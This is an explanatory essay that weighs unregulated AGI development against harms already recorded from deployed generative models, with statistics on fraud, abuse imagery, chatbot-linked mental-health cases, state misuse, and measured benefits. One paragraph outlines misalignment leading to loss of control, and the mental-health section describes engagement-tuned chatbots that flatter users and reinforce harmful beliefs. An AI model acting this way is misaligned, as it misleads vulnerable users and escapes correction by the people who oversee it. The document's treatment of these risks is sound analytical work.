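# Does unregulated AGI development pose a greater risk than current generative AI models?

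## What is being compared

Generative AI models learn patterns from large amounts of data and produce text, images, audio, video or code on request. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI systems by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it under few legal constraints, and some of their leaders expect to succeed within a few years. People who worry about AI disagree over whether to be more concerned about current models, which have already caused harm, or the race to AGI, whose worst results are still in the future but might be far more harmful. They disagree partly about the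 facts and partly about what "AGI", "unregulated" and "greater risk" mean, and the answer depends on which meanings are used.

### Generative models, frontier models and AGI

Developers make a generative model by feeding examples to a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units, and adjusting the strength of the connections between units whenever the output is wrong. After enough adjustments, the network can produce new material of the same kind. A deployed model is one that customers or the public can use; others are available only inside the company that made them.

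*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) explains that generative AI runs on foundation models, which take a great deal of data and computing power to produce and can then support many different applications. It defines frontier models as the most capable foundation models at a given time, whether or not their makers have released them. Its examples for March 2025 included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, but newer models have long since overtaken both. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the laboratory Google DeepMind, proposes a test instead. A standards body would choose a set of benchmarks, update them regularly, and count as "Frontier-class" any model that passes certain thresholds.

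AGI is harder to define. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 and that Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, coined it again independently in 2001. Gubrud meant systems that rival the brain and could be used wherever a task would otherwise need human intelligence. Later definitions differ on what a system has to match. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses an economic standard, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Baum and Villasenor, 2023, *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?*). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a psychological one, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities worth 10% each and adapts tests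 that psychologists use on people. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to go on learning from new experience. Both models have since been superseded, but their results show that a system can earn a respectable total while completely lacking one of the abilities.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose testing a system on ten mental faculties and giving the same tests to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They would report where the system falls among those people on each faculty, rather than combine the results into a single score. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample, while one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost everyone in it.

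Legg has his own scale for such differences, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI can do everything human minds have done, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. Superintelligence greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The time between these stages might be short if there is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI does the research that produces a more capable one.

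Some researchers would drop the term "AGI". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general, so defining general intelligence by human ability is contradictory, and that a definition nobody can measure is hardly a definition. These are fair objections to the term, but they matter less to the question of risk, because a system's danger depends on what it can do and whether people can stop it.

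### Where the boundary blurs

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, belongs on both sides of the comparison because it is both a deployed generative model and a frontier model. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) lists computer use, web browsing and software engineering among its strengths. These are the skills of an AI agent, a system that uses tools and takes actions in pursuit of a goal with little or no human oversight. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes that the company has reached AGI, according to Axios (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Within days, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, but financial markets did not react (Roytburg, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, 2026). Legg thought it was too early to say so (Constantin, *Google DeepMind launches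 the DeepMind Institute*, 2026).

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang had offered a definition or a test. The Society looked at results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent must explore an unfamiliar environment and work out the goal without written instructions. The same model, Astra, scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Burnell and colleagues had already argued for testing whole systems, including their tools, because testing a model in isolation is a poor guide to how it will perform in use. The same applies to risk, since a model that is harmless in a chat window may be less so when it has memory, a browser and access to a user's passwords.

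Developers regard today's products as steps towards AGI. OpenAI describes the second phase of its history as deploying systems, learning from how people used them and continuing towards AGI. Hassabis told Axios, in *DeepMind CEO* (2026), that the coming year of agents would be "a little bit like a practice run". So for anyone who accepts Brockman's view, the two things being compared are nearly the same. A workable division is between harm from models that the public can already use and harm that more capable successors might do, including those still inside laboratories.

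AGI development is unregulated when no public authority has binding power to inspect, slow or stop it, though regulation can be partial. A company that publishes its own safety plan is still unregulated if it is free to abandon the plan. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated such plans in 2025 and that most risk management remained voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of it into law. Rules that cover only released models do not apply to models a company uses only internally. Hassabis describes the current situation as "an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race". Many people doubt that companies will keep to voluntary plans because, in an AI race, each developer or state gains by being first and loses ground by spending time on safety.

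The question describes only AGI development as "unregulated", although much of what deployed models do is also subject to few binding rules. Comparing unregulated AGI development with well-regulated current models may prejudge the answer. A fair comparison assumes the same level of regulation for both, or else states how much of the difference in risk comes from regulation and how much from the technology.

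### A short history of the dispute

In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critique of large language models, the generative models that work with text. They objected to the energy used in training, the prejudices that models absorb from web text, and fluent output that readers mistake for understanding. None of these problems depended on machines becoming more intelligent than people. In March 2023, four months after the launch of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors replied within days that the letter focused on an imagined future and ignored what companies were already doing to people. That May, the heads of OpenAI, Google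 DeepMind and Anthropic and prominent researchers signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

Capabilities have since grown faster than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical events, had greatly underestimated the pace. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes how AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis and proofs that separated major algebraic complexity classes, all in ten days of November 2026. Human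 researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. In September, the directors of the DeepMind Institute, a forum for essays on AGI that Constantin describes, wrote that current systems fail at some basic tasks and that they expect those gaps to close soon. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing, a deliberate slowing of capability growth so that safety work can keep up.

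Three positions recur in this history. The apocalyptic view is that a race to AGI or superintelligence carries an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual scenario begins with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend, and leads to loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. The beneficial view is that AGI will do enormous good if people build it responsibly. Hassabis expects it to have perhaps ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. The present-harms view is that the danger that deserves attention is the harm that existing models and the companies behind them do to people now. One person can hold more than one of these views, and Hassabis, for example, also signed the extinction statement.

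### Hazard, harm and risk

The OECD's *Name it to tame it* distinguishes a hazard, which could cause harm, from an incident, in which harm has occurred. Android Authority reported that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's framework, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding every step. That ability is a hazard even if nobody ever misuses it. If a criminal uses it to break into a hospital's network and the hospital has to cancel operations, patients are harmed. The risk for a given year combines the probability of such a break-in with its severity. The OECD gives the example of a chemical plant, where the risk from an explosion is greater if many people live nearby.

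Some of the risk would exist without the new technology. Criminals broke into hospital networks long before Astra. Marginal risk is the risk that a technology adds. For a model, Bengio and colleagues define it as the increase beyond the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. Researchers estimate it with uplift studies, which compare how well one group does a task with the model and how well another does it with, for example, only a web search. The choice of baseline matters a lot, because if each developer compares its model only with the previous one, ten releases in a row can each add very little risk while the total grows large.

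### Four meanings of "greater risk"

"Greater risk" may refer to the harm already done, the expected harm over a stated period, the worst possible outcome, or the harm a regulator could prevent for a given effort. Road crashes and pandemics, for example, can rank differently depending on the measure.

The record of harm already done is the firmest evidence about the past, but it can mislead if the period it covers happens to miss a rare event. From 2009 to 2018, road crashes killed more than ten million people, while the one new influenza pandemic of those years killed some hundreds of thousands. A comparison of deaths at the end of 2018 would therefore have put roads first by a wide margin. In 2020 and 2021, the COVID-19 pandemic led to about 15 million excess deaths, by the World Health Organization's estimate, while road crashes killed just over two million people.

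Expected harm is meant to account for rare events. It is the sum, over everything that might happen in a period, of each outcome's probability multiplied by its harm. Roads kill about 1.2 million people a year with little variation, so that is also their expected annual toll. To use invented probabilities for pandemics, a 2% chance each year of one that kills 15 million gives an expected toll of 300,000, which is lower than that of roads. Adding a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic that kills a billion raises the expected toll by a million to 1.3 million. Pandemics then rank above roads, but only because of a probability that no record can confirm. The length of the period matters even more for AI, because a system that does not exist yet may do no harm in the next twelve months and a great deal over twenty years.

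Risks are easier to rank by their worst possible outcome. One car crash seldom causes another, so a terrible year on the roads looks much like an ordinary one, whereas infections spread, so a bad year can be far worse than usual. But this measure ignores probability, so a remote disaster counts as much as a likely one. It also depends on how severe the worst outcome is taken to be. Catastrophic harm means very large harm short of extinction, but studies set different thresholds for it, so an estimate of the chance of catastrophe means little without its threshold. Google DeepMind's 145-page safety paper of April 2025 covered preventing "severe harm" from AGI but, as Fortune (2025) observed, did not specifically explain how AGI might lead to extinction.

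How much harm can be prevented depends on who is acting and what tools they have. A transport ministry can buy crash barriers and speed cameras, and engineers can estimate fairly well how many lives these will save. The same money spent on watching for new viruses will probably save nobody this year, though it might help to stop an outbreak that would have killed millions. Although a small country can cut its own road deaths, it cannot prevent a pandemic that begins abroad by itself. Its government could consistently believe that pandemics are the greater danger in expectation and still spend the next million on crash barriers.

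## Harms recorded from deployed generative models

Police complaints, charity hotlines, surveys, lawsuits and company investigations have all recorded harms from deployed models, but they count different things. Complaint lines record only crimes that people noticed and reported, while surveys can also reach victims who never told anyone. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence that AI-generated media cause harm to be robust, but found little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is. The scope of their 2026 review also excludes bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered, so it gives only a partial account of present harm.

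### Fraud and impersonation

Fraudsters often have to impersonate someone, sometimes for weeks. Chat models write fluent messages and can keep up thousands of slightly different conversations at once. Voice-cloning software can imitate a grandchild in trouble or a chief executive ordering a payment. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speakers 80% of the time.

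The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to its *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* puts the totals for all internet crime at 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion in losses, so AI-linked cases made up about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. Investment scams, some of which use fake videos of celebrities or executives, accounted for $632 million of the AI-linked losses. Businesses reported losing about $30 million to AI-assisted messages and calls from people posing as bosses or other officials, and families lost more than $5 million to callers imitating a relative in distress.

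Americans over 60 reported losing about $7.7 billion to internet crime in 2025, more than a third of the total, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. These losses include fraud with and without AI.

The count of AI-linked cases depends on victims mentioning AI, and many may not notice it. Investment fraud of all kinds cost more than $8 billion, and the FBI takes the gap between that figure and the $632 million linked to AI as a sign that victims often miss AI's role. They probably do, but the gap does not prove it, because most fraudsters may have worked without AI. Other victims are too embarrassed to file a complaint at all. The count may also include cases where a victim blamed AI for messages that a person wrote.

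Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case that suggests how many people complaint counts may miss. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, although about three in four of the profiles were personas run by Claude, Anthropic's model. Users paid to keep talking. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 personas held conversations with at least 25,000 people. By comparison, the FBI received 626 complaints of AI-linked romance fraud in all of 2025. Anthropic does not say how many users paid or how much they lost.

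### Sexual images made without consent

Image tools can turn an ordinary photograph of a person into realistic sexual pictures or videos of them. Many of the tools are free or cheap, require no skill and let the user stay anonymous. The victims are overwhelmingly women and girls. Most "nudify" apps explicitly target women, and schools have reported pupils using the apps on classmates.

Surveys provide the most useful figures on intimate images generated without consent because they show what share of people are affected. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated such images of them. The true share may be higher, since some victims never learn that the images exist. In the UK, 15% of adults reported having seen deepfake pornographic images, but that figure measures exposure to the material rather than how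 many people it depicts.

Most figures on harm to children come from organisations that find or receive illegal material. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet, identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024 (IWF, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown*, 2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,440, and 65% of them fell into the most severe legal category (IWF, *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels*, 2026). Reports containing AI-generated child sexual abuse material rose from 193 to 491 (The Independent, *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*, 2026).

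The increase that year was therefore 14%, 154% or more than 26,000%, depending on whether one counts files, reports or videos. If the counts of files and videos use the same definitions, the number of still images fell by about a third while the number of videos rose sharply. The *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025* puts confirmed reports of all kinds at 311,610, more than 600 times the 491 with realistic AI material. Some of the others may contain AI material that nobody recognised, since, according to *Infinite violations* (Desmarais, 2026), investigators find it increasingly hard to tell synthetic images from photographs.

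Many of the AI videos show real, recognisable children. In Britain, under-18s can use a service called Report Remove to ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down. According to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*, 397 reports in 2025 included images that the child believed to be fake, as did 420 in the first six months of 2026. The service first let children flag images as fake in 2025, so part of the increase may come from more of them using that option. The figures also include fakes made with ordinary editing software.

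The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the US hotline for reports of child sexual exploitation, received 4,700 reports with some link to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and it says none of the material it reported was AI-generated. None of Amazon's reports contained information that investigators could act on. Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre at Stanford, cites Bloomberg's explanation that the first 380,000 arose because Amazon scanned the data it used to train its models and found copies of known photographs of real victims.

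Among the remaining reports, NCMEC's *The work never stops* lists more than 7,000 about users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse material, and about 30,000 more about users who had tried to generate it by uploading a file. Reading the 1.5 million as a count of AI-generated abuse would therefore overstate the recorded amount many times over. The photographs in Amazon's data are evidence of terrible crimes, but they were not generated by AI.

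### Users' mental health

A chatbot can hold a long and intimate conversation at any hour, and training on users' approval may reward it for agreeing with them when a friend would object. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which products tuned for engagement fostered dependence, reinforced harmful beliefs or encouraged dangerous acts. Companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner, have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of increasing loneliness and less contact with other people.

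The best-known deaths led to lawsuits against Character.AI, a service on which users talk with invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with one of them. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, alleging that the chatbot had drawn him into a sexualised relationship and that the company had released the product without adequate protection for children. The parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who died in November 2023, filed a similar suit in September 2025. In November 2025 Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats. In January 2026 the company and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle with the families.

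Because the cases were settled, no trial tested whether the chatbots had caused the deaths. That would have been hard to prove, since suicide usually has several causes and a teenager in despair may turn to a chatbot because of problems that began elsewhere. The chatbot might then make the crisis worse, fail to help, or have little effect. Transcripts can show that it responded badly, but not what the teenager would have done without it.

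In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or some 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. But roughly one in twenty American adults reports serious thoughts of suicide each year, so a service of that size would receive many such messages even if it had no effect on anyone's mental health. The estimate is better evidence of how often a chatbot's response might matter than of harm caused by ChatGPT.

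In 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week experiment with 981 people who used a chatbot. The heaviest users tended to be lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot by the end. But the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, so lonelier people may have chosen to talk more. The evidence supports concern about a vulnerable minority, many of them young, but it does not yet show how many deaths or illnesses chatbots have caused.

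### False information

A language model generates text that its training makes likely, so a false answer can read as smoothly as a true one. Bengio and colleagues report that current systems sometimes fabricate information and give misleading advice. Existing techniques reduce these failures, but they remain too common for many high-stakes uses. An AI agent's mistakes are harder to catch because the agent may act on them before anyone can intervene.

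The rate of wrong answers measures a hazard, not the harm that follows. If a chatbot gives some users the wrong deadline for registering to vote, the harm depends on how many of them believe it without checking and lose their chance to vote as a result.

People also use models to spread falsehoods deliberately, and experiments have found that AI-generated text can change people's beliefs. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of 8,221 people in which AI-written propaganda raised agreement with its claims by 21 percentage points, nearly as much as the 23 points for real covert propaganda written by people. In another study, people who discussed trivia questions with an AI system changed their beliefs about the answers by 17 points, compared with 9 after talking to a person.

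Outside the laboratory, getting people's attention often takes a propagandist more resources than producing the message. AI companies that investigated influence operations found little sign that people had shared the material widely. Only about 1% of the content that social media platforms flag as misleading is also classified as AI-generated, although this figure is too low if classifiers miss good fakes. Anthropic describes an operation in Kenya that produced political posts in batches of 50 but reached no real people. Another, which the company links to officials of the United Arab Emirates, ran about 300 fake accounts and drafted testimony for the UN Human Rights Council, but Anthropic could not confirm that the testimony reached its intended audience. So far, the evidence that models can persuade is much stronger than the evidence that they have changed public opinion.

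### Jobs

Evidence on how generative models affect employment comes mainly from payrolls and surveys, because nobody files a complaint when a company decides not to advertise a job. A model that drafts text or code may let an employer hire fewer people, but it may also make the work cheap enough that customers want more of it. Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

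Two studies from 2025 illustrate why economists disagree about generative AI's effect on workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since the technology spread in late 2022. They accounted for shocks that hit a whole firm, such as a drop in sales, but something else that particularly affected junior programmers could still explain part of the fall. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of them.

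Both results may be right. The Danish study followed people who already had jobs, while the American decline was among people starting out, who would be hurt first if firms kept their staff but stopped hiring. Neither study covers 2026, when agents became able to do much longer pieces of work, so older data showing little effect are weak evidence that the effect is still small.

### Criminal and state misuse

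Surveys and hotlines are poor at detecting espionage, but an AI company can sometimes see it when spies use its model. Anthropic describes operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, several of which had already succeeded. A group with apparent ties to Russian state espionage copied mail from at least eight organisations and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Criminals Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion network stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment-card records. They also got into an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records.

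Surveillance affected whole populations. One consultant used Claude to build a platform for Mali's intelligence service that can monitor about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. Anthropic banned the account, but the platform kept running because it was on the service's own machines. An Iranian organisation that used Claude claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in one year. Most state surveillance in these cases focused on dissidents, ethnic and religious minorities, and exiles, whom the same governments had targeted before.

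The weapons-related cases are hazards, unlike the stolen records, which are harm that has already happened. A cell in northern Yemen test-fired a guided rocket after using Claude to develop its guidance software. The test appears to have failed, and Anthropic has no evidence that the cell put a working weapon into service. The company also describes five biological research efforts that could help either medicine or weapons development. It does not assert that the scientists meant any harm or see the cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat.

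Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and new, and it warns that they are not typical, so nobody can use them to estimate how often people misuse Claude. They also come from a single company judging the effects of its own product. Still, they include a comparison with the time before AI, which complaint figures rarely offer. According to Anthropic, a Chinese intelligence unit that monitors religious affairs once needed many teams of analysts, but a single office with an AI assistant now produces thousands of investigations a month.

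People did serious damage without Anthropic's most capable models. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, all of this misuse involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no misuse of the more capable Fable and Mythos classes in its cyber cases, which it attributes partly to stronger safeguards. Limited access may also have helped, since Mythos 5 is not open to the general public.

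### From a count to marginal risk

Two public databases, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor and the AI Incident Database, collect cases largely from news coverage. The OECD's monthly count of incidents involving AI-generated content has risen significantly since 2021. The rise could come from more harm per use, more users, or more journalists writing about AI. A single entry may cover anything from one faked photograph to a fraud with thousands of victims. The databases are therefore good evidence that a type of harm occurs, but not of how often it does.

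The FBI recorded 4,356 complaints of AI-linked investment fraud in 2025, or about 1.3 per 100,000 US residents, assuming a population of about 340 million. Investment fraud of every kind led to 72,984 complaints, or 21.5 per 100,000, so AI featured in about 6% of them. Both rates are slightly too high because some complaints come from abroad. The AI-linked count may be too low, since the FBI's breakdown by type of crime covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI.

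Marginal risk is the part of that rate that AI added. Investment scams are much older than chatbots, and some of the 4,356 victims would have lost money to a scam written by a person. If that were true of half of them, a share invented for illustration, AI would have added 2,178 complaints, or 0.6 per 100,000. The FBI's data don't show the true share because they include no comparison group of people whom fraudsters approached without AI.

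Another method is to compare 2025 with the earlier trend. Complaints of investment fraud rose by 21% between 2023 and 2024, from 39,570 to 47,919. Another 21% rise would have brought them to about 58,000 in 2025, but the actual figure was about 15,000 higher. If AI that victims did not notice caused the whole excess, it added 4.4 complaints per 100,000, more than three times the recorded rate. But a cryptocurrency boom or wider knowledge of the complaint centre could also have increased the number. Fraudsters were also already using AI in 2024, so the baseline includes some of its effect.

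| Assumption about investment fraud in 2025 | Complaints added by AI | Per 100,000 US residents |
|---|---|---|
| All the AI-linked cases would have happened anyway | 0 | 0 |
| Half would have happened anyway | 2,178 | 0.6 |
| None would have happened anyway | 4,356 | 1.3 |
| AI caused all growth above the previous year's rate | about 15,000 | 4.4 |

Even in the first row, AI may have caused harm. The average loss was about $145,000 in AI-linked investment complaints, against $117,000 in the others. If AI accounts for the difference, it added about $123 million to these victims' losses without increasing their number. Alternatively, large criminal operations, which would have stolen more anyway, may be the most likely to use AI.

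## Benefits measured and benefits promised

Researchers can measure some benefits of generative AI more reliably than they can measure AI-assisted fraud. They can give an AI tutor to a random half of the classes in a school, whereas a comparable experiment with fraud would be unethical. The two halves should otherwise be alike, so a large enough difference in their later test scores probably comes from the tutor. Trials like this support a modest version of the view that AI is beneficial, limited to products that people already use. The larger claims for AGI, such as cures for most diseases, rest on forecasts.

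### AI tutors

Education trials usually express gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' scores vary. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, pupils in half of the classes spent about half of their lessons working in pairs with Gemini, Google's chatbot, while a teacher introduced each topic and led a discussion afterwards. Their scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other classes, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate. Stronger pupils gained most, and the trial's figures imply that a pupil who started one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06 standard deviations.

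Pupils in Tennessee gained less. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools for two years. Randomly chosen year groups used the practice website Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in remedial mathematics sessions. These pupils gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without AI. The tutor may have added little because the pupils seldom used it. The median pupil sent it messages on only a third of practice days, and most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Still, the programme cost about $15 per pupil per year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand.

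An AI tutor seems to have harmed students at a large American public university. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 instructors of 2,379 undergraduates to teach with or without a study assistant built on GPT-4o. Among sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in online coursework by 0.90. The estimated loss across all courses was 0.29, but the evidence for it was weaker. Students whose parents had not been to university lost more than twice as much as the others. Almost three-quarters of requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on a student's own work.

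A larger trial, with about 7,200 students, found the opposite. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, and scores in exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations (interval 0.06 to 0.59). Li and colleagues credit the instructors' freedom to design the tools, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Liu's instructors also chose their assistant's course materials and could set it to tutor students rather than instruct them directly. What students had to do with the AI may matter more. Most of Li's instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they saw an answer, and the lessons in Sierra Leone also had a set structure. In Tennessee and in Liu's trial, students largely decided whether and how to use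 the tutor.

Teaching quality is probably not the main obstacle. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other experiments, compared with a median of 0.10 for educational programmes of all kinds. AI tutors therefore probably help on average, but simply adding a chatbot to a course may have no effect on students' learning or even harm it.

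### Productivity at work

Software developers adopted generative AI early, and researchers have studied them more than most other workers. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined trials covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers who could use an early assistant that suggested code as they typed completed 26% more tasks.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found the reverse in early 2025, when experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks for which they could use AI. In a second trial, begun that August, tasks with AI took 18% less time for developers from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero (METR, 2026). METR believes the true gains were larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do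 them without AI, so the trial missed much of the work on which AI helped most. Agents have also improved considerably since then.

Writing code faster does not increase the output of finished software by the same proportion. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used records from more than 100,000 developers to compare those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because people who choose to adopt a tool may differ from those who do not. Developers using the full range of tools, including autonomous agents, saved 180% more batches of code changes, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. More new apps appeared in major app stores, but judging by ratings and downloads, people did not spend more time on new apps overall.

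Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with the idea of weak links. Production has several stages, and when AI speeds up one of them, the slower human stages hold back the total. Economists measure how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of another by the elasticity of substitution. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which is low. Suppose, for illustration, that code (C) and human review (H) have equal weight, and both start at 1. The standard formula then gives output as

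Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If people review no more than they do now, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%. To raise output further, AI would also have to take over some of the reviewing.

Office work has similar limits. Marginal Revolution's *AI and time allocation* (2025) quotes the results of a six-month trial with 6,000 workers, half of whom received an AI tool for email, documents and meetings. Those who used it spent three fewer hours a week on email but no less time in meetings, which they could not shorten without their colleagues' cooperation.

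AI can also improve the quality of work without making people more skilled. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month experiment with patent lawyers. Access to an AI assistant raised the quality of their drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after ten days and 0.38 after 90, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*. When the lawyers later worked unaided, mainly the experienced ones showed better judgement. David Autor warned young professionals about an "illusion of competence", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed every stage, so the results could be biased if those who dropped out differed from those who stayed.

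### Scientific results

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is strong evidence that AI can help produce important new knowledge. Many theorems that mathematicians had proved only by assuming the hypothesis are now fully proved. The benefit to everyone else is harder to estimate, since people sometimes find practical uses for pure mathematics only decades later. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a formal proof without waiting for an experiment.

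In biology, someone has to test an idea in cells, animals and eventually people. Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo, announced in 2024, designs proteins that attach to a chosen target, such as part of a virus. In laboratory tests, between 9% and 88% of the designs for each of seven targets attached, and none attached to an eighth. Attaching to the target is an early step towards a medicine, which must also be safe, reach the right tissue and make patients better.

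Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target for rentosertib, a drug for a deadly scarring disease of the lungs, and to design the molecule. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on a placebo. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the result is promising but uncertain. Insilico found the drug candidate in about 18 months, but took almost four more years to get the results of this mid-stage trial.

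### Amodei's forecast for disease and poverty

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is one of the best-known accounts of how AGI might benefit people. Amodei dislikes the term "AGI" and writes instead of "powerful AI", a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. He predicts that such systems would make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years, helping to prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, and perhaps double the human lifespan.

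The forecast requires biology to advance about ten times as fast as it does now. Amodei acknowledges that cells grow at their own speed and that experiments take time. But he argues that a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drive much of the progress in biology, and that talented researchers could have made many of them years earlier. If so, more intelligence would produce more such discoveries and better ways to run experiments.

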